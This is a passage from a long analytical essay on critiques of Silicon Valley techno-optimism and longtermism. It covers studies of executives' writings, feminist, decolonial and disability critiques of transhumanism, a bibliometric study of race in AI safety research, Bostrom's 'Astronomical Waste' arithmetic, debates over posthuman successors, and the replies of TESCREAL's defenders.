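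AI safety fits awkwardly into all three accounts. A person with a bunker has less reason to prevent a disaster, but people who fear superintelligence generally think no bunker would help. Peter Thiel, a central figure for Durán, is openly hostile to people with this fear. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* describes the four lectures on the Antichrist that Thiel gave in San Francisco in 2025. According to recordings obtained by the Washington Post, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

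### What the executives write

Most of these critics choose their own quotations. Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to be more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He listed 19 executives and investors with great power over AI, and collected book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He kept two texts by each of the seven most prolific authors, including Altman, Andreessen and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

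The "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's name for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled individual sentences that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, and others that responded to worries about AI. He counted the labels per thousand words and gave the most important ones double weight. This produced two scores for each text:

- **Adherence** is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it.
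- **Balance** is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it runs from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly divided).

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the authors varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily against it. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and treated technology as the main driver of progress. In 13, the authors acknowledged risks and then justified them or offered a remedy that preserved their faith in technology. The exception was Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledged no risks.

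Under this scoring, a technical solution to a risk counts double as support for the doctrine, while a non-technical one counts against it. An executive who called for more alignment research would therefore score as more devoted to technology than one who called for regulation, even if both were equally worried about AI risk.

Pérez-Urbina also reports that the authors became more enthusiastic after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The evidence for this is weak. Ten of the 14 texts date from after the launch, so most of the highest scores should come from that period even if attitudes had not changed. Only two authors, Sundar Pichai of Google and the investor Vinod Khosla, have one text from each period, though both did become much more favourable to technology. Pérez-Urbina suggests that technical breakthroughs, investment and rivalry with China caused the general shift. If he is right,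 the executives' philosophy was at least as much a response to events as a cause of them.

### Ideas or profit?

Barbrook and Cameron took their title from *The German Ideology*, in which Marx and Engels mocked philosophers who fought phrases with other phrases and left the world unchanged. A materialist can make the same objection to most of the critics above. On this view, companies race to build AI because they expect to make money, and governments help them because they want power. If every executive gave up longtermism, they would find another justification. The ideology still has a modest use, however. Barbrook told Schneider that the Californian ideology exists to mobilise skilled workers "behind big capital and corporations".

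What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 may be the best evidence for the materialists. The company's non-profit board, which included people concerned about AI safety, used its formal power to dismiss Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him, and nearly all the staff threatened to follow. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The staff may have been loyal to Altman or to the mission, but many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale.

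Becker argues that the billionaires mean what they say. In his Guardian article *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, he calls it a mistake to dismiss their visions as deliberate distractions, because those visions are central to how they see the world. He does not deny that they profit, but he told Hendrix that they have found a philosophy that convinces them their own interests and humanity's are the same. Someone who sincerely believes this may take risks that a cynic would avoid, and may feel entitled to ignore the law.

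Belief and salesmanship are often impossible to separate. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that the prospect of AGI was a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk may fully believe the pitch, but he also profits if it persuades investors.

Government policy offers a better test, because officials don't usually own the companies. Farrell says prominent members of the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. The restrictions cost American chipmakers sales, so corporate profit alone cannot explain them. But Farrell relies on private conversations that others can't check, and ordinary military rivalry would also have been a reason for the policy.

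Farrell also compares the AI pioneers to Max Weber's Calvinists. Weber argued that the fear of damnation drove Protestants to work hard and save, which helped start modern capitalism. Farrell asks, without answering, whether the dream of eternal life similarly led people to build AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. Weber also thought that capitalism, once established, no longer needed the religion, and the AI industry may no longer need its early believers either. DeepMind and OpenAI needed them at first, but companies can now raise tens of billions of dollars from people who have never heard of the singularity, so refuting the singularitarians would probably change much less than it would have in 2010.

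## Feminist, decolonial and disability critiques of the posthuman future

Technology executives and AI safety researchers often talk about what would be good for "humanity". Scholars in feminist theory, Black studies and disability studies have long distrusted the word, because people who claim to speak for everyone tend to have a particular kind of person in mind. Some now make this complaint about the posthuman future and about people who want to protect humanity from AI.

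### The wish to leave the body

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that would scan a patient's brain layer by layer, simulate each layer in a computer and discard the tissue. The patient would then wake up inside the machine. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles thought this was a nightmare, and in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) she tried to explain how intelligent people had come to believe in it.

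Hayles traces the idea to the founders of information theory and cybernetics in the 1940s. Claude Shannon defined information as a quantity that does not depend on what a message means or what carries it. He intended the definition for communications engineering, but others applied it to living things and came to see a person as a pattern that could move from one medium to another without loss. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, also puts this belief at the core of the movement, ahead of the bodily enhancements it is better known for. Hayles objects that information always exists in some physical medium, and that a mind formed by a body would not be the same mind without one.

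The feminist part of Hayles's argument concerns who could ignore the body. European philosophers tended to identify a man with his reason and treat his body as something he owned, while they associated women, labourers and colonised people with bodily life. Hayles argues that this rational owner could pass for a universal human only if nobody mentioned sex or race. An uploaded mind is the same rational owner without a body. Synapsis' *Therapy or Enhancement* (2025) makes a similar complaint about "morphological freedom", the transhumanist principle that people may do what they like with their bodies. That principle treats the body as a commodity its owner can upgrade or replace, whereas the essay calls it "the very core of experience".

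Hayles, who does not oppose technology, is a critical posthumanist. For these scholars, "posthuman" means roughly a person who has stopped thinking of humans as self-sufficient minds set above animals and machines. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, considers it "rather facile" to imagine the posthuman as a creature about to supplant us. Critics disagree about whether transhumanists care too much or too little about humanity. The blog post *Longtermism is merely a more acceptable mask for transhumanism* argues that longtermists keep humans at the centre of the universe and so are not posthumanists at all. But CASTAC's *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere* (2017) denies that transhumanism is even a kind of humanism, because transhumanists are so anxious about extinction and so enthusiastic about nonhuman flourishing.

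Hayles's objection works best against uploading. Somebody who hopes to live to 200 in good health is not trying to escape the body, and even most people who want to upload themselves expect to have some kind of simulated body. Her point that information needs a medium also allows for that medium to be silicon. Whether a computer could have experiences is an open question that we cannot settle by studying the history of cybernetics.

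### Wynter's "Man"

In a 2003 decolonial essay, the Jamaican novelist and philosopher Sylvia Wynter argues that every society has an account of what a human being is and uses it to decide whose well-being matters. Medieval Christians measured people against the redeemed believer. From the Renaissance onwards, European thinkers measured them against rational man instead. They classed Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as deficient in reason, which helped to justify taking their land and labour. In the nineteenth century the standard became biological, and Europeans took poverty and subjection as signs that natural selection had not favoured a person.

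Wynter calls the figure behind these modern standards "Man", a white, middle-class Westerner. People mistake a description of him for a description of the species, an error she calls "overrepresentation". A policy that secures Man's well-being then looks like a policy for everyone.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, apply this to AI. They argue that the accepted scope of "safety" determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. They first cite the frameworks in which leading AI companies define when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. These frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Most of them would not require a company to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black people looking for housing or work. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions because they cover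 discrimination.

One objection is that extinction would kill Black people too, and a person does not need to share Man's outlook to want to avoid that. Wynter's argument has more force against the other half of the definition of existential risk, the loss of humanity's "potential", because somebody has to decide what that potential is. It also has force when people ask others to put up with a present harm for humanity's sake. Silva and Oduro also fault AI ethics, citing earlier work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that used Wynter to criticize the field for treating Western philosophy as universal.

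### Enhancement and disability

To call a change an enhancement, you need some idea of which bodies and minds are better. Disability scholars object that such rankings usually place disabled people at the bottom. They often contrast a medical model of disability, which locates the problem in the person's body, with a social model, which locates much of it in the surroundings. For example, a wheelchair user can't enter a building with steps, but a ramp removes the difficulty without changing the user.

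*Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) states the charge most bluntly, calling transhumanism a eugenic worldview. It says that understanding ableism, white supremacy or heteropatriarchy requires understanding all three. The post starts from Bostrom's racist email, but that email is much better evidence of his views on race than of his views on disability.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes gives a more careful argument in *The Minority Body* (2016). She thinks physical disability is a way of being different that does not by itself make a person worse off. Many disabled people say they like their lives, and she sees no good reason to discount what they say. Her opponents reply that if she were right, there would be nothing wrong with disabling a healthy person. Barnes answers that it is wrong to interfere so drastically with anyone's body without consent, even if the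 change is neutral. Her view is hardest to accept for conditions that cause constant pain or early death, which are among those transhumanists most want to eliminate.

Transhumanists can also correctly say that they consider everyone's body inadequate, since everyone ages and dies, so they don't single out disabled people as the only ones in need of improvement. But disabled people are still furthest from their ideal.

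Brennan replies that many disabled people depend on technology. Some need ventilators to breathe, premature babies need intensive care, and Brennan takes a daily pill, which costs pennies, for a disease that would otherwise make life unlivable. This is a strong answer to Torres, who wrote in favour of slowing or stopping technological innovation and ending attempts to control nature, but a weaker one to disability scholars, who rarely want either. Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology who has a prosthetic leg and hearing loss, coined the word "technoableism" for the belief that disabled people are broken and that technology will fix them.

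Shew and others mostly object to how people choose the technology and to the promises they make about it. *Imagining technologies for disability futures* (The Lancet, 2022) describes the stream of promised treatments as often "wearisome" for disabled people, who may be excited but also have to think about practical matters such as access. *Disability, Digital Technologies and the Ambivalent Allure of Posthumanist / Transhumanist Futures* (BMJ, 2025) criticizes the assurance that others will stop devaluing disabled people once technology has offset their differences. This assurance implies that disabled people should change, although the people who devalue them could change instead. Someone can accept these criticisms and remain a transhumanist. Brix, in *Anarchotranshumanism*, wants a version of the movement that rejects every form of domination, including abled people's domination of disabled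 people.

Brennan partly agrees, conceding that many people find the posthuman vision unappealing, and thinks the discussion needs more people who did not read science fiction obsessively at 16.

### Race in safety research

Silva and Oduro wanted to test Wynter's argument as well as apply it. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three-quarters came from machine-learning conferences, a fifth from conferences on language processing, and 2.5% from three conferences on AI ethics. They made three predictions and said in advance what would contradict each:

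- Research on racial harm would not spread through the mainstream conferences as safety research grew there.
- Safety researchers would rely on measurements of models, and would seldom use evidence from people, deployed systems or audits.
- Researchers would describe racial harm as an ethics problem, even when a safety measure had caused it.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept 8,374 possible safety and ethics papers. A later version of the model reviewed these and removed any in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded the methods, the evidence and any mention of race or of harm to people.

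Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and in 2025 there were slightly fewer of them than safety papers. The two fields looked very different:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
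| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| mention race | 0.4% | 10.5% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it just as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and uses it to look for bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss the control of AGI. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers across both fields that treat race as a substantial topic, 55% appeared at the three small ethics conferences, and only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

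Several papers found that filtering toxic language, or training models to behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics, even though safety techniques caused the harm.

All three predictions held, but partly because of the definitions used. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes the separation of race from safety partly true by construction, so they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the labels. Two of these are less independent than they sound. The number of safety papers that mention race depends on which papers the model labelled as safety. The vocabulary measure counts "bias" and "fairness" as ethics words, but these are the usual words for racial harm in computer science.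 Place of publication is a better measure and shows a strong pattern, although it is not very surprising that people who study racial harm go to conferences that welcome the subject.

A broader definition of safety would also have changed which papers counted as safety research. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had previously classified papers from overlapping conferences. Silva and Oduro classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety, and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. They chose the narrow definition because companies' frameworks use it. That is reasonable, but it means their results do not describe everyone who works on making AI safe.

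The language model's labels seem fairly reliable. A second model, from a different family, almost always agreed with it about whether an abstract named Black communities, but agreed less often about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. One author then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. Neither model saw more than the title and abstract, so the count of eight would miss safety researchers who tested for racial bias but did not mention it there.

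A more serious problem is that most safety abstracts do not mention people at all. Over a third of the papers are about interpretability, and a paper on how a neural network works internally has little reason to mention people of any race. Silva and Oduro did not count how often safety papers name other groups, so they cannot tell whether the field overlooks Black people in particular or people in general. By their figures, ethics papers are about 28 times as likely as safety papers to mention race. If we count only papers that mention harm to people, and assume that these include all the papers that mention race, the ratio falls to about four. This rough check suggests that most of the difference, but not all of it, arises because safety researchers write less about people in general.

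Silva and Oduro also conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They did not measure severity, so this remains an interpretation. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems or ways to control them. This counts against the view that safety researchers are obsessed with the apocalypse, although much of that work appears in preprints, workshops and company reports, which Silva and Oduro left out.

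### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

The people whom critics accuse longtermists of putting first do not exist yet, and most of them would live in space. The usual source for their number is a short paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
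2. A computer that used the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so computers around all the stars could perform 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The computers could therefore run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs nearly 10²⁹ lives.

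Bostrom repeats the calculation for readers who doubt that a computer could be a person. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean about 10¹⁴ fewer lives. For comparison, Eliot notes in *Astronomical Waste* that about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space quickly. A settled universe could last for billions of years. Waiting ten million years would lose only 1% of a future that lasts a billion, so a utilitarian should accept that delay to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The post *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* quotes his advice to maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace, so citing his paper as a reason to race towards AGI misreads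 it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss from never settling space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from settling it late.

The argument needs several premises, and different critics reject different ones:

- **Humans can settle other stars.** Becker doubts that we could even live on Mars.
- **Digital minds would be people.** Hayles denies that a mind can leave its body unchanged. The argument needs this premise only for the larger figure.
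- **The lives would be worth living.** Torres argued in 2018 that settlers scattered across space would evolve apart, would have no way to trust or police one another, and would probably fight catastrophic wars.
- **Creating a happy person is good in itself.** Torres rejects this part of total utilitarianism.

Rejecting digital minds or space travel lowers the number of possible future lives but does not refute Bostrom's conclusion. If people never leave the Earth, and ten billion of them live in each century for the next billion years, there will still be 10¹⁷ future lives, a million times as many as there have been so far. His conclusion depends much more on the moral premises. If the wars that Torres predicts made most lives miserable, a bigger population would be worse. If nobody loses anything by not being born, failing to create the 10³⁸ lives is no loss.

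Bostrom notes that people who hold that last view still have reason to avoid extinction. But they also have more reason to hurry than a total utilitarian does, because people alive now may die before the technology arrives. Critics who want to slow AI down may not welcome this implication.

### Space settlement and colonialism

Bostrom calls expansion into space "colonization", and enthusiasts often describe space as a frontier. Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, argues in *Astrotopia* (2022) that companies such as SpaceX have inherited the imperial Christian belief that God gave certain people the right to take new land. European empires also claimed that the land they took was empty. Britain treated Australia as though it belonged to nobody, although Aboriginal people had lived there for tens of thousands of years.

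Advocates of space settlement reply that this time the land really is empty. The worst crimes of colonialism were killing, enslaving and dispossessing people, and no one lives on the Moon. Calling settlement "colonization" recalls those crimes but does not repeat them. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the charge, but some critics make other versions.

One objection to space settlement is that space programmes have already taken land on Earth. Britain and Australia built the Woomera rocket range on Aboriginal country in the 1940s, and France moved families off their land in French Guiana to make room for its launch site at Kourou. Another objection concerns who decides how space is used. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but an American law of 2015 lets companies keep whatever they mine there. In 2024 the president of the Navajo Nation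 objected when a private company tried to land human remains on the Moon, which the Navajo hold sacred. Critics also worry about the settlers, since a worker on Mars could hardly go on strike if their employer controlled the air supply.

These are arguments for better rules and fairer decisions, and settlement could in principle go ahead with both. The rest of space also may not be empty. Mars may have microbes, and nobody knows whether anyone lives among the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's calculation. If someone does, his settlers would face the colonial question of whether they may settle where others already live.

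### Successors and extinction

Torres's most serious charge is that the posthuman future would be a form of human extinction. They told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*) that even in the best outcome of the AGI race, our species ends up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Jacobin (2025) repeats Torres's phrase "human extinctionist preferences" to describe what many Silicon Valley leaders want.

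The charge depends on what extinction means. In *Human Extinction*, Torres distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors. If digital beings replaced every human and flourished, this might not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because they too would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres would say that humanity had died out, and that researchers who promised to protect us from extinction had helped cause it.

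Some people openly welcome successors. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we should prefer it to decide the future in our place. An early website for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, stated that its supporters had "no affinity for biological humans". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interviewer asking Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that the interviewer remarked on it. When pressed, he said yes, but that he also wanted radical change.

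Other cases are less clear. Ord wrote that fulfilling our potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* reads this as welcoming the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. But Ord's sentence is about people changing, and a person who changes has not necessarily died. *Supercedure*, a history of such ideas in futurism and science fiction, notes that many writers expect a gradual transition in which nobody could say exactly when the posthumans arrived. Torres's charge is harder to apply to such a transition, because there might never be a generation that died out.

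Cannon (2024), in *A False Account of Transhumanism*, says that most transhumanists have no interest in human extinction and hope to remain in control of their future. He regards the singularity as a "failure scenario". Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, do propose successors to humanity, but for a world in which the Earth has become uninhabitable for creatures like us. Engineers would give an AI system human-like ways of thinking and behaving, so that something of us survived. Their proposal assumes that humans are certain to die out anyway, which makes it very different from building rivals to a species that could have survived. Torres took up the ethics of extinction in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), and Vilaça (2026) responded in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*.

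Torres also applies the charge to people trying to stop AGI. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. Brennan finds it absurd to call Yudkowsky pro-extinction, and told Religion News Service that he is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan thinks the dispute is really about personal identity. Torres may believe that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would be "not Ozy", but Brennan doesn't think this justifies so much contempt.

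Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive being uploaded. On one common view, you survive as long as somebody in the future has memories and a character that continue yours in the right way, so you could survive an upload. On another, you are a living animal, and the upload is a copy that comes into existence as you die. The first view has trouble with duplicates. If a technician made two uploads of Brennan, they could not both be Brennan, because they would be two different people. Sauchelli asks the same question about the species. If some AI systems could count as "some of us", their survival might mean that humanity had not gone extinct, even if every biological human had died.

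Brennan's reply works for people who become posthuman themselves. If the first view is right, they have survived, and if it is wrong, they have made a fatal mistake about metaphysics but never wanted anyone to die. The reply does not help Faggella, because the successor he has in mind need not continue any particular person's life. It also leaves open what would happen to people who turned down the upload and had to share a planet with much more powerful beings.

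## What defenders reply

Some critics of the TESCREAL acronym dislike Silicon Valley's billionaires as much as Gebru and Torres do. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004 and which favours left-wing policies on technology. In June 2023, he and Eli Sennesh, a researcher who later worked at Vanderbilt University, published the article "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL".

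### The charge of conspiracy thinking

Hughes and Sennesh complain that critics have tied several philosophies into a "toxic, reactionary bundle" and blamed it on "a cabal of Silicon Valley elites". In their view, the critics link advocates of these ideas to supporters of eugenics, racism or right-wing politics and then treat the links as an explanation, a method that always misleads. They quote the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who jokes that the critics imagine futurists meeting in "secret bars" to plot the creation of digital minds. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger says that you can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things. For example, you could attack an atheist by counting the people godless regimes have killed.

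In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres (2026) calls the conspiracy charge "risible". Torres says the acronym describes the ideologies that produced Silicon Valley's worldview, and that Hughes and Sennesh relied on a few social media posts, writing before Torres and Gebru had published anything about it. The timing explains some of the misunderstanding, but the word was already spreading. Torres's first long article on the acronym, in Truthdig that June, mentions that the Financial Times and Business Insider had used or investigated it, and that the Washington Spectator had published an article on the "weird ideologies" behind Silicon Valley's turn to the right.

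The charge of conspiracy theory does not fit Gebru and Torres's paper. A conspiracy theory normally alleges a secret plan, but they rely mostly on public sources, and people who share an outlook can shape an industry without plotting together. The charge does fit some other critics. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris writes that "a conspiracy of tech elites" has hijacked effective altruism to subvert capital markets. He says Bankman-Fried stole money and "handed it over to Anthropic". In fact, Bankman-Fried bought shares in Anthropic, which his company's bankruptcy estate later sold for more than a billion dollars to help repay creditors.

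### Futurism on the left

Hughes and Sennesh also argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore. Technoprogressive Hub's *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding*, a discussion between Hughes and a colleague, traces this tradition from Enlightenment ideas of progress to Alexander Bogdanov, a physician and early Bolshevik, and the "God Builders", Bolsheviks who wanted a religion of humanity to replace Christianity. Bread and Robots' *Transhumanism and Marxism* adds the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a communist for part of his life. Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism* features an interview with a present-day example, Luis Arroyo, who belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America and is vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party. The policies that IEET (2026) describes as "technoprogressive" include a universal basic income, progressive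 taxes and public investment funds.

Hughes and Sennesh worry that wholesale condemnation discourages people on the left from thinking about the future at all, which lets the right decide what new technologies are for. They returned to the subject in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast, where they discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would look like.

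Torres might answer that the bundle's core is "a libertarian version of transhumanism", which seems to exempt Hughes. But Torres also says that the essential requirement for being a TESCREAList is believing that we ought to create posthumans, and a socialist can believe that. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a second political axis that cuts across left and right, with transhumanists on the "up" side. On this scheme, Hughes and Thiel are far apart on economics but close in their hopes for technology.

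Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, doubt that left-wing futurism protects against the right. Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman all say they admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which depict a rich, egalitarian society run by benevolent machines, with an agency called Special Circumstances that uses underhanded methods for good ends. Boucher and McAvan argue that the promise of such a utopia helps to excuse authoritarian politics now. The example shows that people can borrow a left-wing vision without its egalitarianism, though a billionaire's favourite novels are weak evidence about his politics.

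Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism has a left-wing tradition, and this counts against any claim that the movement is reactionary by nature. The tradition matters much less to the question of who started the race to build AGI, because socialist transhumanists did not found DeepMind or fund OpenAI.

### Thought experiments

Brennan, a rationalist, published "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the acronym can help outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, but mainly objects that Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans.

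One of Torres's examples is Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be worse to torture one person or to let more people than there are atoms in the universe each get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse. Brennan replies that nobody will ever face this choice, and that moral philosophy is full of repugnant questions. Philosophers ask whether you should save one child or ten embryos from a burning building because extreme cases reveal where people's principles and intuitions conflict. In Brennan's view, Torres may really be objecting to analytic philosophy, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities. At least one critic would accept part of that description. It's Her Factory's *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction* calls TESCREAL "neoreaction that leans analytic".

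Brennan cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggesting that most ethicists don't act on their conclusions, and admits that effective altruists are unusual, and potentially dangerous, because they act on some of theirs. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train". Brennan thinks everyone should stop somewhere, since a person who concludes that genocide is justified has almost certainly made a mistake, but says it is difficult to find a principled place to do so.

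This is a serious concession. Torres claims in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* that longtermism could justify extreme actions "if taken literally", so it matters a great deal whether anyone takes it literally.

In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried accepted and was willing to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 0.1%. He went on to lose billions of dollars of his customers' money. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, later testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit with utilitarianism.

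Brennan says that every large movement has wrongdoers and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. Plenty of financiers with no interest in philosophy have also committed fraud. Still, Bankman-Fried had endorsed in theory the kind of gamble he took, and condemning him afterwards does not show that the theory played no part.

Torres's other evidence is more ambiguous. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". This is some evidence of his values, and makes Brennan's description of him as profoundly "anti-death" look incomplete, but it is little evidence of his plans, since he spends his time trying to stop companies from building superintelligence. Musk's remark that humanity looks like a "biological bootloader for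 digital superintelligence", which Torres discusses in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, is a prediction rather than a recommendation. In the same article, Musk says that biological intelligence can serve as a "backstop" in case AI proves too brittle.

Some defenders support later versions of longtermism rather than Bostrom's. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have developed versions that avoid them.

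### From arguments to policy and violence

Torres also criticizes Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, which would allow military strikes on countries that develop dangerous AI, even nuclear-armed ones. Brennan cannot dismiss this policy proposal as a thought experiment, and argues instead that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, as NATO countries did when they helped Ukraine. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without some threat of force. That is a fair question, although a treaty enforced by sanctions and inspections would be less dangerous than one enforced by bombing.

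In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Religion News Service reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and other crimes. He had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates denounced the attack. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

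The attack is evidence that fear of AI can contribute to violence, but it fits Torres's warning less closely than it first appears. Torres feared that people would kill for the sake of a vast future utopia, while someone who thinks AI is about to kill everyone alive could turn to violence without caring about utopia.

### Whether the fear needs astronomical numbers

Brennan says that most people who worry about AI expect advanced AI to arrive soon, and that the forecasts they rely on generally put it well before 2100. Brennan knows of no significant group who think the chance of advanced AI in the next two centuries is one in a billion but reorganise their lives around it anyway for the sake of future digital minds.

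If someone puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades at 5%, the expected loss is 400 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, which is alarming even without counting future generations. This is very different from Bostrom's calculation about reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Philosophers call arguments like that "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a mugger promises an enormous reward that is barely possible. Brennan says even longtermists usually treat these arguments as paradoxes to solve. One longtermist, Beckstead, co-wrote a paper on the problem with the philosopher Teruji Thomas.

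Brennan concludes that the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is really about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But one of Brennan's own examples suggests that the philosophy does matter. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that, given this figure, most people should perhaps give climate change slightly more priority, whereas a longtermist should seriously consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. The probability is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the philosophy.

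Philosophy also affects what people think would be lost in an AI catastrophe. Torres objects that a longtermist would consider the trillions of people never born a worse loss than the deaths of everyone alive. Brennan answers that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people because, even if the future matters most, the best opportunities to help it may run out. That describes the funders' current behavior, which could change if their estimates did.

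Brennan's argument succeeds against the claim that fear of AI depends on longtermism. It is much weaker when the probability of catastrophe is tiny, or when people have to decide how much present suffering to accept for a slightly safer future.

### The cost of stopping

Brennan accuses Torres of demanding larger sacrifices than the longtermists do. In 2021 Torres proposed that we "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. Brennan points out that for most of history only about half of children lived to age 15, whereas 96% do today. Economic growth is the only lasting cure for mass poverty that anyone has found. Solar power, one of the best hopes for limiting climate change, has also improved greatly since Torres wrote.

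In *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant similarly objects that Torres is defending a rival morality against longtermism rather than common sense. The participant says this morality is also unusual, but more popular among academics and other elites.

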